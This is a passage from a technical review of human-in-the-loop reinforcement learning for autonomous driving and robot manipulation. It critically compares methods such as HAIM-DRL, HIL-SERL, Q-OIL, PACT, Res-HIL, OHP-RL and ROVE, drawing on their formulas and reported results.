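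| Average speed of the cars behind | Cost as printed | Cost with the two speeds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10 to 8 m/s | −6.39 | 0.86 |
| Stays at 10 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Rises from 10 to 12 m/s | 0.86 | −6.39 |

As printed, the formula rewards the agent for slowing traffic down. Swapping the speeds corrects this but gives a large reward for speeding traffic up, so the cost would also need a lower limit of zero.

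The rule for when to apply the cost also looks reversed. Huang and colleagues set a threshold of −5 m/s² to penalize abrupt braking and ignore gentle braking. But the printed rule applies the cost when the car's acceleration was below −5 m/s² at the previous step and no longer is, which is when hard braking ends. The two mistakes could partly cancel out, because the cars behind may be about to speed up at that point, which would make the printed cost positive. The agent could still delay the cost by braking hard for longer.

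The third slip is in the averaging. The formula adds up speeds taken every tenth of a second but divides by the length of the period, ten seconds, instead of the number of speeds. Read literally, this makes the average about ten times too high and the cost almost exactly 1 for traffic at normal speeds, whatever the agent does. The program may well use correct versions of all three, since the trained agents braked more gently than HACO's. Anyone repeating the work should check the team's released code before relying on the equations.

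### How both costs enter the objective

The policy learns to maximize

$$\psi\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\,Q^{\text{EX}}(s,a)-\varphi\,Q^{\text{IM}}(s,a)$$

The first three terms come from HACO: the proxy value, the encouragement to vary actions, and the expected total cost of future takeovers. The last term is the expected total of future disturbance costs, discounted the same way. Huang and colleagues set ψ, β and φ to 1, and suggest raising φ where traffic flow matters more.

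Suppose an action leads ten steps later to hard braking that slows five cars by 2 m/s, with a disturbance cost of 0.86. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the action's score by 0.78. If the action instead leads to a takeover ten steps later, with the agent's and person's actions at right angles, its score falls by 0.90. The braking therefore lowers the score nearly as much as a fairly serious disagreement between the agent and its instructor.

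The cost does not depend on why the car braked. Stopping for a child who runs into the road incurs the same cost as stopping for no reason, if the cars behind slow down equally. The agent has to learn from the instructor's corrections that it should stop for the child despite the cost.

### Thirty thousand steps against a million

Huang and colleagues trained HAIM-DRL on 50 MetaDrive road layouts and tested it on other layouts without human help. One driver with seven years' experience supervised the training and controlled 7,759 of the 30,000 steps. The table compares the results with those of algorithms that used MetaDrive's reward function. The first two of these algorithms also received a penalty for collisions, and the third had a separate limit on collisions.

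| Method | Environment steps | Training time | Collisions in training | Test return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 42 hours | 2,780 | 385 | 83% |
| PPO, collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 42 hours | 27,510 | 305 | 67% |
| SAC, collision limit | 1,000,000 | 42 hours | 1,980 | 352 | 71% |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 65 minutes | 30 | 354 | 85% |

HAIM-DRL did not clearly drive better than SAC with the collision penalty. Its success rate was two percentage points higher, but SAC's success rate varied by 32 points between runs, and SAC had the higher return. Speed may explain part of the difference in return, because faster driving raises the return and MetaDrive limits cars controlled by a steering wheel to 40 km/h.

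The saving in environment steps is much clearer. HAIM-DRL passed a test return of 300 after 10,000 steps, while the reward-based methods needed 200,000. This 20-fold difference is better evidence than the training budgets because it compares how many steps the methods took to reach the same return. However, SAC eventually reached a return well above 300.

The difference in hours is less informative. A million steps in 42 hours is 6.6 steps per second, slower than the 7.7 with a person at the wheel. A simulator that doesn't have to wait for a person should be able to run faster. The team trained eight baseline runs at once on two graphics cards, so a different setup might have taken far less time. The comparison also leaves out the human time needed to write the reward function, because MetaDrive already had one.

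HAIM-DRL's agents had about one collision per thousand training steps, compared with 2.0 for SAC with a collision limit, 2.8 for SAC with a penalty and 27.5 for PPO. Takeovers therefore at least halved the collision rate, but most of the gap in total collisions comes from HAIM-DRL's shorter training, as in the earlier MetaDrive experiments.

As in the HACO study, HG-DAgger and IWR did worse, with success rates of 4 and 61 per cent in single runs.

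### What the disturbance cost added

Removing the disturbance cost from HAIM-DRL leaves HACO's objective. The first two columns below therefore show two attempts at nearly the same method.

| | HACO | HAIM-DRL without the disturbance cost | HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Success rate | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Test return | 350 | 347 | 354 |
| Steps under human control | 8,369 | – | 7,759 |
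| Disturbance rate | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.023 or 0.0023 |

The cost did not change the success rate and raised the return by 7 points, less than the 11-point spread between HAIM-DRL's own runs. Huang and colleagues also write that the cost speeds up learning, but they report only final scores for the version without it, which cannot show how quickly the agent learned.

The best evidence for faster learning is the comparison with HACO during training. After 20,000 steps, HAIM-DRL succeeded on 80 per cent of test drives, and the person controlled about 20 per cent of steps, compared with 30 per cent for HACO. Huang and colleagues attribute the faster progress to the second teacher. Over all of training, the person controlled 610 fewer steps with HAIM-DRL than with HACO, or about 80 seconds of driving. The totals varied by about 460 steps between runs. With three runs per method, a gap at least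 this large would appear about 18 per cent of the time even if the methods were equally good, according to a standard t-test. The driver also decided when to take over, so a slight change in habits between runs could have produced the gap.

These results support the claim that explicit intervention reduces the number of environment steps needed, at least compared with learning from MetaDrive's reward. They don't show that implicit intervention reduces it further. Testing that would require several more runs without the disturbance cost and a count of the steps each agent needs to reach a fixed success rate.

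The other ablations, each run once, matched what Li and colleagues found with HACO. The agent did much worse when takeovers were fewer and longer, and it hardly ever succeeded without the cosine takeover cost.

The disturbance cost reduced the agent's disturbance of traffic, but it is unclear by how much. HAIM-DRL's disturbance rate is 0.0023 in the main results and 0.023 in the ablation results. The second figure is probably right, because the text reports a rate of about 0.02 after 20,000 steps. If so, the cost reduced the rate by about a third, from 0.035. If the first figure is right, the reduction was 93 per cent.

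The comparison with reward-based methods also depends on which figure is used for HAIM-DRL. The disturbance rate was 0.015 for SAC with the collision penalty, 0.019 for SAC with the collision limit and 0.021 for PPO. If HAIM-DRL's rate was 0.023, all three disturbed traffic slightly less than HAIM-DRL, which was designed to avoid doing so, and the claim that HAIM-DRL beats traditional methods on traffic flow does not hold.

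Huang and colleagues also plot one drive for each method. The HACO car stopped three times and sometimes braked harder than 10 m/s², while the HAIM-DRL car stopped once, at a roundabout. The simulated cars behind followed the same IDM formula that the training cost uses, so neither this example nor the disturbance rate shows how real drivers would react.

### A second simulator and a later method

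In CARLA, HAIM-DRL succeeded on 38 per cent of test drives after 8,000 training steps, compared with HACO's 35 per cent. The disturbance rate was 0.0121 for HAIM-DRL and 0.0137 for HACO. The team gives no spread for these figures, so the differences between the two takeover methods could be due to chance.

*Sky-Drive* (2025) presents the team's own simulation platform and describes a test of HAIM-DRL on it, but it reports the original CARLA results, so this is not a replication. The platform also uses "implicit" for signals that do come from a person, such as facial expressions, eye movements and heart rate.

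Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, took a different approach to traffic knowledge. Their method, PE-RLHF, has no disturbance cost. It uses a conventional driving program as a second source of corrections, in case the person makes a mistake. The program controls speed with the IDM and changes lanes with a rule called MOBIL:

$$\Delta a_{\text{own}}+p\,\bigl(\Delta a_{\text{new follower}}+\Delta a_{\text{old follower}}\bigr)>\text{threshold}$$

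Each Δa is the change in acceleration that a lane change would bring, and p measures politeness. Suppose changing lanes raises the car's own acceleration by 1 m/s², lowers the new follower's by 0.8 and raises the old follower's by 0.1. With p = 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.1) = 0.65, so the car changes lanes if the threshold is below 0.65.

When the person takes over, a group of neural networks estimates the values of the person's action and the program's. The car carries out the person's action if its value is higher by at least a small margin, and the program's action otherwise. The agent then learns from the chosen action, using HACO's losses.

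The team presents this as a guarantee that training will be at least as safe as the driving program alone. The proof assumes the value estimates are right. The program also acts only after a person takes over, so it cannot help if the person doesn't notice a danger.

In the experiments, experienced supervisors had spent at least 20 hours in the simulator, and novices less than one hour.

| Supervisor and method | Steps under human control | Collisions in training | Success rate |
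|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, HACO | 14,400 | 166 | 75% |
| Novice, PE-RLHF | 8,810 | 35 | 83% |
| Experienced, HACO | 9,210 | 37 | 82% |
| Experienced, PE-RLHF | 7,860 | 17 | 85% |

The second source of corrections helped novices most. By about 25,000 steps, the computer was replacing almost all their actions with the program's. Yet the program drove poorly by itself, with a success rate of 31 per cent, because it often got stuck behind cones and broken-down cars.

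Huang and colleagues report that PE-RLHF's performance levelled off after about 15,000 steps with an experienced supervisor, compared with 25,000 for HACO. But PE-RLHF's value estimates came from a warm-up, set at 10,000 steps, in which the person drove continuously. The 7,860 human-controlled steps in the table cannot include these. If we add the warm-up, PE-RLHF also took about 25,000 steps to level off, and it used almost twice as many human-controlled steps as HACO.

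The later study also shows how much the baselines vary. It reuses HAIM-DRL's earlier success rate of 85 per cent without a new test, but the rate for SAC with a collision penalty falls from 83 to 65 per cent, so HAIM-DRL's lead grows from 2 points to 20. PE-RLHF without the driving program should closely resemble HACO, but it reached only 73 per cent.

An independent repeat of HAIM-DRL would be valuable, since none of these comparisons is one. When Peng and colleagues repeated HACO with a steering wheel and different settings, it succeeded on only 36 per cent of drives. HAIM-DRL uses the same pair loss, so it may be equally sensitive to such changes.

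### Whether the method avoids reward engineering

Huang and colleagues describe HAIM-DRL as reward-free. They argue that nobody can write a formula that covers overtaking, giving way, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers. The description is fair for the part of the method that learns proxy values from the person's choices, since the agent never receives MetaDrive's reward during training.

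The disturbance cost, however, is a reward function with the sign reversed. It scores steps by a formula, and the agent learns to minimize the total. The team chose the formula's shape, the ten-second prediction, the five following cars, the braking threshold and the weight. They added the threshold to avoid penalizing the agent for minor braking, which is the kind of adjustment reward designers make. No person supplies any part of this signal during training.

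The takeover cost combines human intervention with reward engineering. A person decides when to take over and shows the correct action, but the team chose the formula that turns these into a penalty. That choice matters a great deal, because the agent stopped driving when the penalty was fixed at 1.

The team could reply that "reward-free" refers to learning how to drive. The disturbance cost covers one side effect that a person in the driver's seat may struggle to judge. It relies on an established traffic model, and its weight was simply 1. Without this cost, the agent still succeeded on 85 per cent of drives, so its driving skill must have come from the person.

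This is a reasonable defence of the label, but it relies on the same result that weakens the claim about speed. If the agent drives equally well without the disturbance cost, the cost mainly adds a preference about traffic. Adding such a preference by hand carries the usual risks of reward engineering. The cost is not potential-based, so it can change the best policy, and as printed, it would reward the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

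PE-RLHF depends on a reward more directly, although its designers also call it reward-free. The networks that choose between the person and the driving program learn their values from a reward at each step. If that reward is badly designed, they could choose the program even when the person is right.

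## Adding demonstrations and takeovers to learning from a task reward

HACO, PVP and HAIM-DRL avoid a task reward because good driving is hard to put into a formula. Many robot tasks don't have this problem. For example, a plug is either in its socket or not, and a program can usually detect which from a camera image, so a sparse reward for success is easy to set up. Such a reward also lets the robot become faster and more reliable than its teacher. Because a robot seldom earns this reward by chance, many systems have people help it succeed sooner.

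### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

One way to add demonstrations is to record a person doing the task, along with the reward at each step, and put the recording in the replay buffer of an off-policy learner. In the 20-step chain described earlier, a single demonstration gives the agent a rewarded step before it has acted. Every time Q-learning goes through the recording, the reward's effect moves back at least one step, so after 20 passes every correct action has a positive value. The agent then starts exploring from a route that works.

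However, a recording leaves most actions untried. Because Q-learning builds on the highest value it finds, an untried action with an accidentally high value can spoil the estimates for many states. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, prevented this with an extra loss on the demonstration steps:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max_{a}\bigl[Q(s,a)+m(a)\bigr]-Q(s,a_{\text{human}})$$

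The margin m(a) is 0 for the person's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the person went left, and the network's value estimates are 0.5 for "left", 0.6 for "straight" and 0.1 for "right". Adding the margins gives 0.5, 1.4 and 0.9, so the loss is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The loss is zero only when the estimate for "left" exceeds each of the others by at least 0.8.

The DQfD agent first trains only on recorded demonstrations, then starts to play. Its new experience overwrites its own old steps but never the demonstrations. The agent trains more often on steps whose value estimates are still badly wrong, and demonstration steps get a bonus that makes them more likely to be picked. The mix of demonstration steps and the agent's own steps therefore changes during training. In the hardest games, the share of demonstration steps grew over time because the agent kept reaching new screens where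 it needed them.

A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and 12 times. Over the first million steps, DQfD beat a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and the other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The demonstrations also improved the final result in some games. DQfD outplayed the best demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation fell short of the person in every game. In Road Runner, the demonstrations only sped up learning, since the learner without them caught up after 36 million steps. Hester and colleagues also tested a learner that started with the demonstrations in its buffer but had no margin loss, and it did clearly worse than DQfD in both games they tried.

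The margin loss has a drawback, which is that it keeps favouring the person's action even after the agent has found a better one. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, clone the person's action only where the critic values it above the agent's own:

$$\ell_{\text{clone}} = \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \lVert \pi(s)-a_{\text{human}}\rVert^2\;\bigl[\,Q(s,a_{\text{human}})>Q(s,\pi(s))\,\bigr]$$

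The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the critic rates the person's grip at 0.6 and the agent's at 0.4, the agent copies the person. Once the critic rates the agent's grip at 0.7, the agent stops copying.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations per task, recorded in virtual reality. They counted the environment steps until performance stopped improving. The method needed a quarter as many steps as the same learner without demonstrations to learn to push a block, and half as many to learn to slide a puck. It also learned to pick up a block and hold it in the air, which the learner without demonstrations never did because it almost never grasped the block by chance. Even poor demonstrations helped, since only seven of the 100 for the sliding task succeeded.

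Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that a learner needs neither pretraining nor copying. Their method, RLPD, makes three changes to a standard off-policy algorithm. It takes half of every batch from the earlier recordings and half from the agent's own experience, much as IWR and PVP do with takeovers. It rescales the critic's internal signals (*layer normalization*), which limits the value the critic can assign to any action, including untried ones. Finally, it updates the networks many times per environment step, using a group of critics to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data.

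On some simulated benchmarks, RLPD performed up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods. SERL, a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. *SERL* (2024) gives as reasons that RLPD can start from prior data and keep improving with experience.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Demonstrations show the way to the reward but not the way out of the robot's own mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, added live takeovers to *SERL*. Their system, HIL-SERL, works like this:

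1. The operator steers the robot through about ten attempts, which takes around five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of everything else. A neural network learns to tell them apart, usually with over 95 per cent accuracy, and supplies the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts practising. If it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse and then lets go. The computer stores human-controlled steps in both the demonstration buffer and the robot's own buffer, and the robot's steps only in its own.
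4. Meanwhile, RLPD trains the policy on equal shares of both buffers and regularly sends the new version to the robot.
5. The operator takes over less often as the robot improves, until it succeeds alone.

HIL-SERL updates the critic on human-controlled steps in the same way as on any others, and the policy moves towards an operator's action only if the critic gives it a high value. Because the policy isn't trained to copy the operator, the robot can find a better correction if the operator's was clumsy. Discounting also rewards faster success. With a discount factor of 0.98, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.36 and a success after 25 steps is worth 0.60.

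The team compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of runs and about as many takeovers but learned by cloning. The table shows six of the tasks, with 100 test trials for each.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
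| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fitting a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of every task, though 100 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. With a similar amount of human help, HG-DAgger averaged 54 per cent success over the ten individual tasks in which the team tested it. This difference in final performance shows what a task reward adds to takeovers, since HG-DAgger had no reward to learn from.

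A second experiment, with three tasks, shows more clearly what takeovers add to a reward. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the tasks. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, and no takeovers, it succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with the memory card, none with the dashboard and all of them when flipping an object in a pan. The full system reached 100 per cent in all three. The extra demonstrations therefore could not replace takeovers in the two assembly tasks, although flipping did not need them. For knocking a block out of a tower with a whip, the team used demonstrations but no takeovers, because the movement was too fast for a person to correct usefully.

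How people take over also matters. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because early in training this makes the critic overestimate values and can destabilize learning. They recommend short, specific corrections, though they report that their own first takeovers tended to be long.

Other teams that used HIL-SERL as a baseline have not consistently matched its perfect scores. Its success rate averaged 58 per cent over five tasks in one 2026 comparison, and ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the task in two others. These teams chose different tasks, sometimes with far less training time, and each was promoting its own method. Still, the results suggest that HIL-SERL is less dependable than the original figures imply.

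### Credit for the mistake before a takeover

One suspected reason is that a rescue makes the preceding mistake look good, as it can in PVP. Suppose a robot jams a plug against the edge of a socket, and the operator takes over and successfully finishes the insertion in ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the critic may credit the action that caused the jam with as much as 0.90 of the reward. HIL-SERL's update limits this because it uses the action the robot would choose next instead of the operator's. But a network trained mostly on successful human actions near the jam may give similar robot actions nearly the same value.

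This is a problem for any method that tries to make more of takeovers by rewarding them. The method in *Q-OIL* gives the robot a small bonus, b, for every step under human control. The team had found that people's corrections were often poor, so it wanted a reason to try them without an obligation to copy them. As the PVP experiments showed, an agent that earns a reward for human-controlled steps can learn to get into trouble. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics with different targets:

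$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{task critic:}\quad & r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\\
\text{optimistic critic:}\quad & r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')
\end{aligned}
$$

Here I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the robot's own choice in the next state. The policy learns to maximize the optimistic critic's values. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus, so the bonus raises the value of the person's action but does not propagate to earlier actions.

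In the earlier example of a five-step takeover, a bonus of 0.1 per step could add 0.37 to the value of the mistake before the takeover if there were only one critic. With two critics, the bonus adds 0.1 to each human action and nothing to the mistake.

The experiments confirm that the second critic is needed. In simulation, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 hardly changed success with two critics but reduced it with one. In a simple 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over all the states the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal.

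The bonus is also meant to fade by itself. Training draws steps from the buffer at random, so bonus steps make up a smaller share as takeovers become rarer. If the person controls 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, the share falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The fading is incomplete because the old steps keep their bonus, so an action that only the person ever took will always be valued slightly too highly. The harm should be small, because the default bonus is only 0.025 and the reward for a success is 1. The bonus can change the robot's choice only between actions whose values are already very close.

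Q-OIL also clones the person's actions, with a low weight of 0.1. On a real robot arm, one operator taught it to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg, with up to 10,000 environment steps per task. Its success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also completed about 90 per cent more successful attempts per thousand steps. Every method had a limited number of steps, so these results mainly show that Q-OIL learned faster. The other methods might have caught up with more steps, and in simulation most methods reached high success rates when the corrections were perfect.

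### Lowering the value of the mistake

Two other methods from 2026 act on the mistake directly. Both resemble RLIF, which learned only from a penalty before each takeover, but they also learn from the task reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, start by locating the mistake. Their method, PACT, trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate from the camera images how much of the task is complete. If the estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from the start of the drop until progress resumes or the person steps in. It then checks whether the critic agrees with the person:

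$$A = \max\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})-Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\bigr)$$

If the critic assigns a value of 0.8 to the robot's action and 0.5 to the person's, A is 0.3. PACT subtracts the full 0.3 from the target of the last marked step and progressively less from earlier marked steps, which are less likely to have caused the takeover. It also trains the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the robot's proposed action.

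If the critic already assigns a higher value to the person's action, A is zero and the targets don't change. A critic that ranks the actions correctly during the rescue can therefore still overestimate the value of the steps that made the rescue necessary.

| Average over five real-robot tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
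| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

PACT improved both training speed and final success rate. Liu and colleagues describe it as 1.3 times faster, but this probably understates the gain because it compares only training times, and PACT also ended with a higher success rate. The largest difference was in an assembly task, where PACT succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for HIL-SERL.

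Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use a fixed penalty and also shorten what the robot has to learn. They first clone a policy from 20 demonstrations and freeze it. A second network then learns a *residual*, a correction that the robot adds to the frozen policy's action:

$$a = a_{\text{frozen}} + a_{\text{residual}}$$

The residual starts at zero, so the robot begins with the skill it already has. When the operator takes over, the difference between the operator's action and the frozen policy's action becomes a training target for the residual. If the frozen policy wants to move 4 millimetres right and the operator moves 1 millimetre left, the target is 5 millimetres left.

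The last three steps before a takeover lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points, starting with the step closest to the takeover. Only the first two takeovers in a run carry this penalty. The penalties are tiny next to the 10 points for success, but removing them slowed learning in a test on an easy peg-insertion task. The full method reached 100 per cent success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92 per cent after half an hour and still needed frequent help. Without cloning the operator's corrections, it reached only 20 per cent.

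The team measured success both after ten minutes and at the end of training, which separates learning speed from final performance. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks. All figures are averages of three training runs.

| Task | HIL-SERL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
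| Peg, hard | 30% | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Fitting a lid into a vent | 10% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 0% | 66% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

For the pegs, nearly all of the gain is in speed. For the cable, HIL-SERL had not succeeded after 45 minutes, but Luo and colleagues spent six hours on the timing belt, so it might have learned with more time. When HIL-SERL did succeed, it moved faster than Res-HIL, fitting the lid in 2.0 seconds compared with 6.0, because a residual that stays small keeps much of the original policy's slowness.

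The lid task also shows a weakness of simple success rewards. In all of the 16 per cent of trials counted as failures for HIL-SERL, the robot pushed the lid straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first. This could damage the parts, but a reward that checks only whether the lid is in place does not penalize it.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also compared takeovers with further demonstrations. Recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour, so the 80 beyond the first 20 took roughly 48 minutes. With three cameras, cloning all 100 gave a success rate of 92 per cent, which Res-HIL matched after ten minutes of supervised practice. With two cameras, the advantage was much smaller. Res-HIL reached 88 per cent after 45 minutes of practice, compared with 80 per cent for cloning with the extra demonstrations.

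### Takeovers as preferences

HACO and PVP use the comparison between the person's action and the rejected one to train the critic. *OHP-RL* leaves the critic to learn from the task reward and uses the comparison to train the policy:

$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = g(s)\,\bigl(\lVert a-a_{\text{human}}\rVert-\lVert a-a_{\text{rejected}}\rVert\bigr)$$

The robot's action a moves towards the person's and away from the rejected one. The *gate* g(s), a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly. A separate network learns the gate from the critic's opinion of the person's action and the one the robot would choose now:

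$$g_{\text{target}}(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a)\right)}}$$

If the person's action is worth 0.9 and the robot's 0.4, the gate's target is 0.62. If the robot later finds an action worth 0.1 more than the person's, the target falls to 0.48. The gate never closes completely in states where people have taken over. With a success reward of 1, values should mostly lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. In states from the robot's own practice, training pushes the gate towards zero.

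The team tested six methods on a real robot arm. One of them, SiLRI, trains an extra policy to copy what the human does during takeovers and keeps the main policy close to that one. The table shows how often each method succeeded without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HACO | PVP (modified) | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
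| Pushing a ball | 26% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 4% | 34% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL's advantage in final performance comes from the ball task. Several methods matched its final performance on the bell task, but OHP-RL learned faster and needed fewer takeovers. HACO learned to drive without a reward but almost never succeeded on these tasks, so the driving results may not carry over to other tasks. OHP-RL's success rate on the bell task fell to 34 per cent when the team removed learning from the reward, and was 76 per cent with a fixed gate of 0.5.

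OHP-RL and SiLRI performed almost equally on the sandbag when the corrections were helpful. When the operator moved the robot to a safe area without bringing it closer to finishing the task, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent, and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52. Such corrections do more harm to copying because it uses the person's exact movement as the correct action. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes another approach, shaping the critic's values around the person's actions.

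### Improving pretrained robot models

The methods above mostly train a small network for one task. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large network, pretrained on recordings of many tasks, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With some demonstrations of a new task, it may already succeed part of the time. Takeovers and rewards are then used to remove the remaining failures.

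In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a VLA that learns from its own practice and human corrections through a method called RECAP. *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics, uses a version of RECAP as a baseline and builds on the same idea. Both methods train a critic to estimate the value V of each state. They then score each short stretch of movement by its *advantage*, which is how much better it went than the critic expected:

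$$A = \text{rewards during the stretch} + V(\text{state after}) - V(\text{state before})$$

In ROVE, each step normally has a reward of −1, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. Suppose a stretch of 16 steps takes the robot from a state worth −100 to one worth −70. Its advantage is the 30-point gain in value minus 16 for the steps, which is 14. If the robot fumbles and only reaches a state worth −95, the advantage is −11. ROVE labels the 30 per cent of stretches with the highest advantage as good and the rest as bad, and the VLA learns to imitate all the stretches, with their labels attached. When the robot works alone, the program steers its movements towards the "good" label. This lets the model learn from failures without copying them, and no critic is needed at run time.

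RECAP, as the XPENG team implemented it, labels all human corrections as good once the operator has settled in. This is risky for humanoid robots, whose operators wear a motion-capture suit and a headset, have to match the robot's pose before taking over, and get little sense of touch. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at first. ROVE therefore treats the start of a takeover as an adaptation stage and places a 500-point penalty at its end. Everything before that point, including the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, counts as leading to a failure. The recovery that follows keeps its value.

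The critic also has to cope with a mixture of good and bad attempts. ROVE fits it with a loss that gives more weight to outcomes better than the estimate:

$$\ell = w\,(\text{outcome}-V)^2,\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if the outcome is at least } V\\ 1-\tau & \text{if it is worse}\end{cases}$$

Suppose half the recordings from a certain state finish in 20 steps, for a total of −20, and the other half fail, for a total of −520. The average is −270. With τ = 0.9, the loss is smallest at V = −70, which is much closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Because the critic scores states and not actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands.

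Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. It had the best average of the methods tested, including RECAP. HG-DAgger, which copies the takeovers, did worse than the model trained only on demonstrations. ROVE's gains are in final performance, and the tests were small, with 20 trials for the whiteboard and 30 for the toaster. The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation stage is weaker. With other settings equal, moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of three trials out of 20.

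Q-OIL trained a VLA for a two-armed robot on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it and learned a residual on top, as in Res-HIL. The baseline was the same method with the takeover bonus set to zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Human control without bonus | Human control with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
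| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both versions became much better than the original VLA at the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. The bonus helped with the harder second part. For the bottle, the difference over 30 trials is too large to be luck in testing. The coffee result comes from ten trials per method, and two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. The training budgets were similar, so the bonus improved what the robot achieved with a given amount of practice, but the final scores don't show how long the version without it would have needed to catch up.

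*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two more ways to improve a VLA with people's help. ConRFT combines cloning with Q-learning to reduce the practice needed, and HAPO uses takeovers to steer the model away from unwanted movements. The paper objects that such methods use reinforcement learning for the whole task, when the stages of a manipulation could be separated. Res-HIL and the residual version of Q-OIL partly avoid this problem, because the frozen policy already handles the easier stretches and practice goes mainly into correcting the rest.

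## When people take over, how well they correct, and what it costs

Learning from takeovers depends on a supervisor who notices trouble in time and knows how to respond. Many experiments replace this person with a program that follows a fixed rule, such as taking over whenever its own action would be better than the robot's. If real people behave differently, these experiments can favour the wrong method.

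### When people step in

Before designing its bonus for human-controlled steps, the *Q-OIL* team recorded how eight people, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm. Each person supervised three tasks while the robot learned with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 runs totaled about 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of them.

To judge the steps, the team trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its value estimates. When the only reward is for success, the value of a state is roughly

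$$V^{*}(s) \approx \gamma^{\,d(s)}$$

where d(s) is the number of steps that policy would need to finish. The value rises as the robot gets closer to success.

The robot's actions were about as good where people took over as elsewhere, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Takeovers instead followed steps in which the value had stopped rising or started to fall. A gripper that hovers beside a can, for example, makes no single bad movement, but the supervisor eventually loses patience.

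RLIF's theory and MILE's formula depend only on the current state and action, so neither describes this behaviour. PACT, which looks for a drop in progress before each takeover, fits it better.

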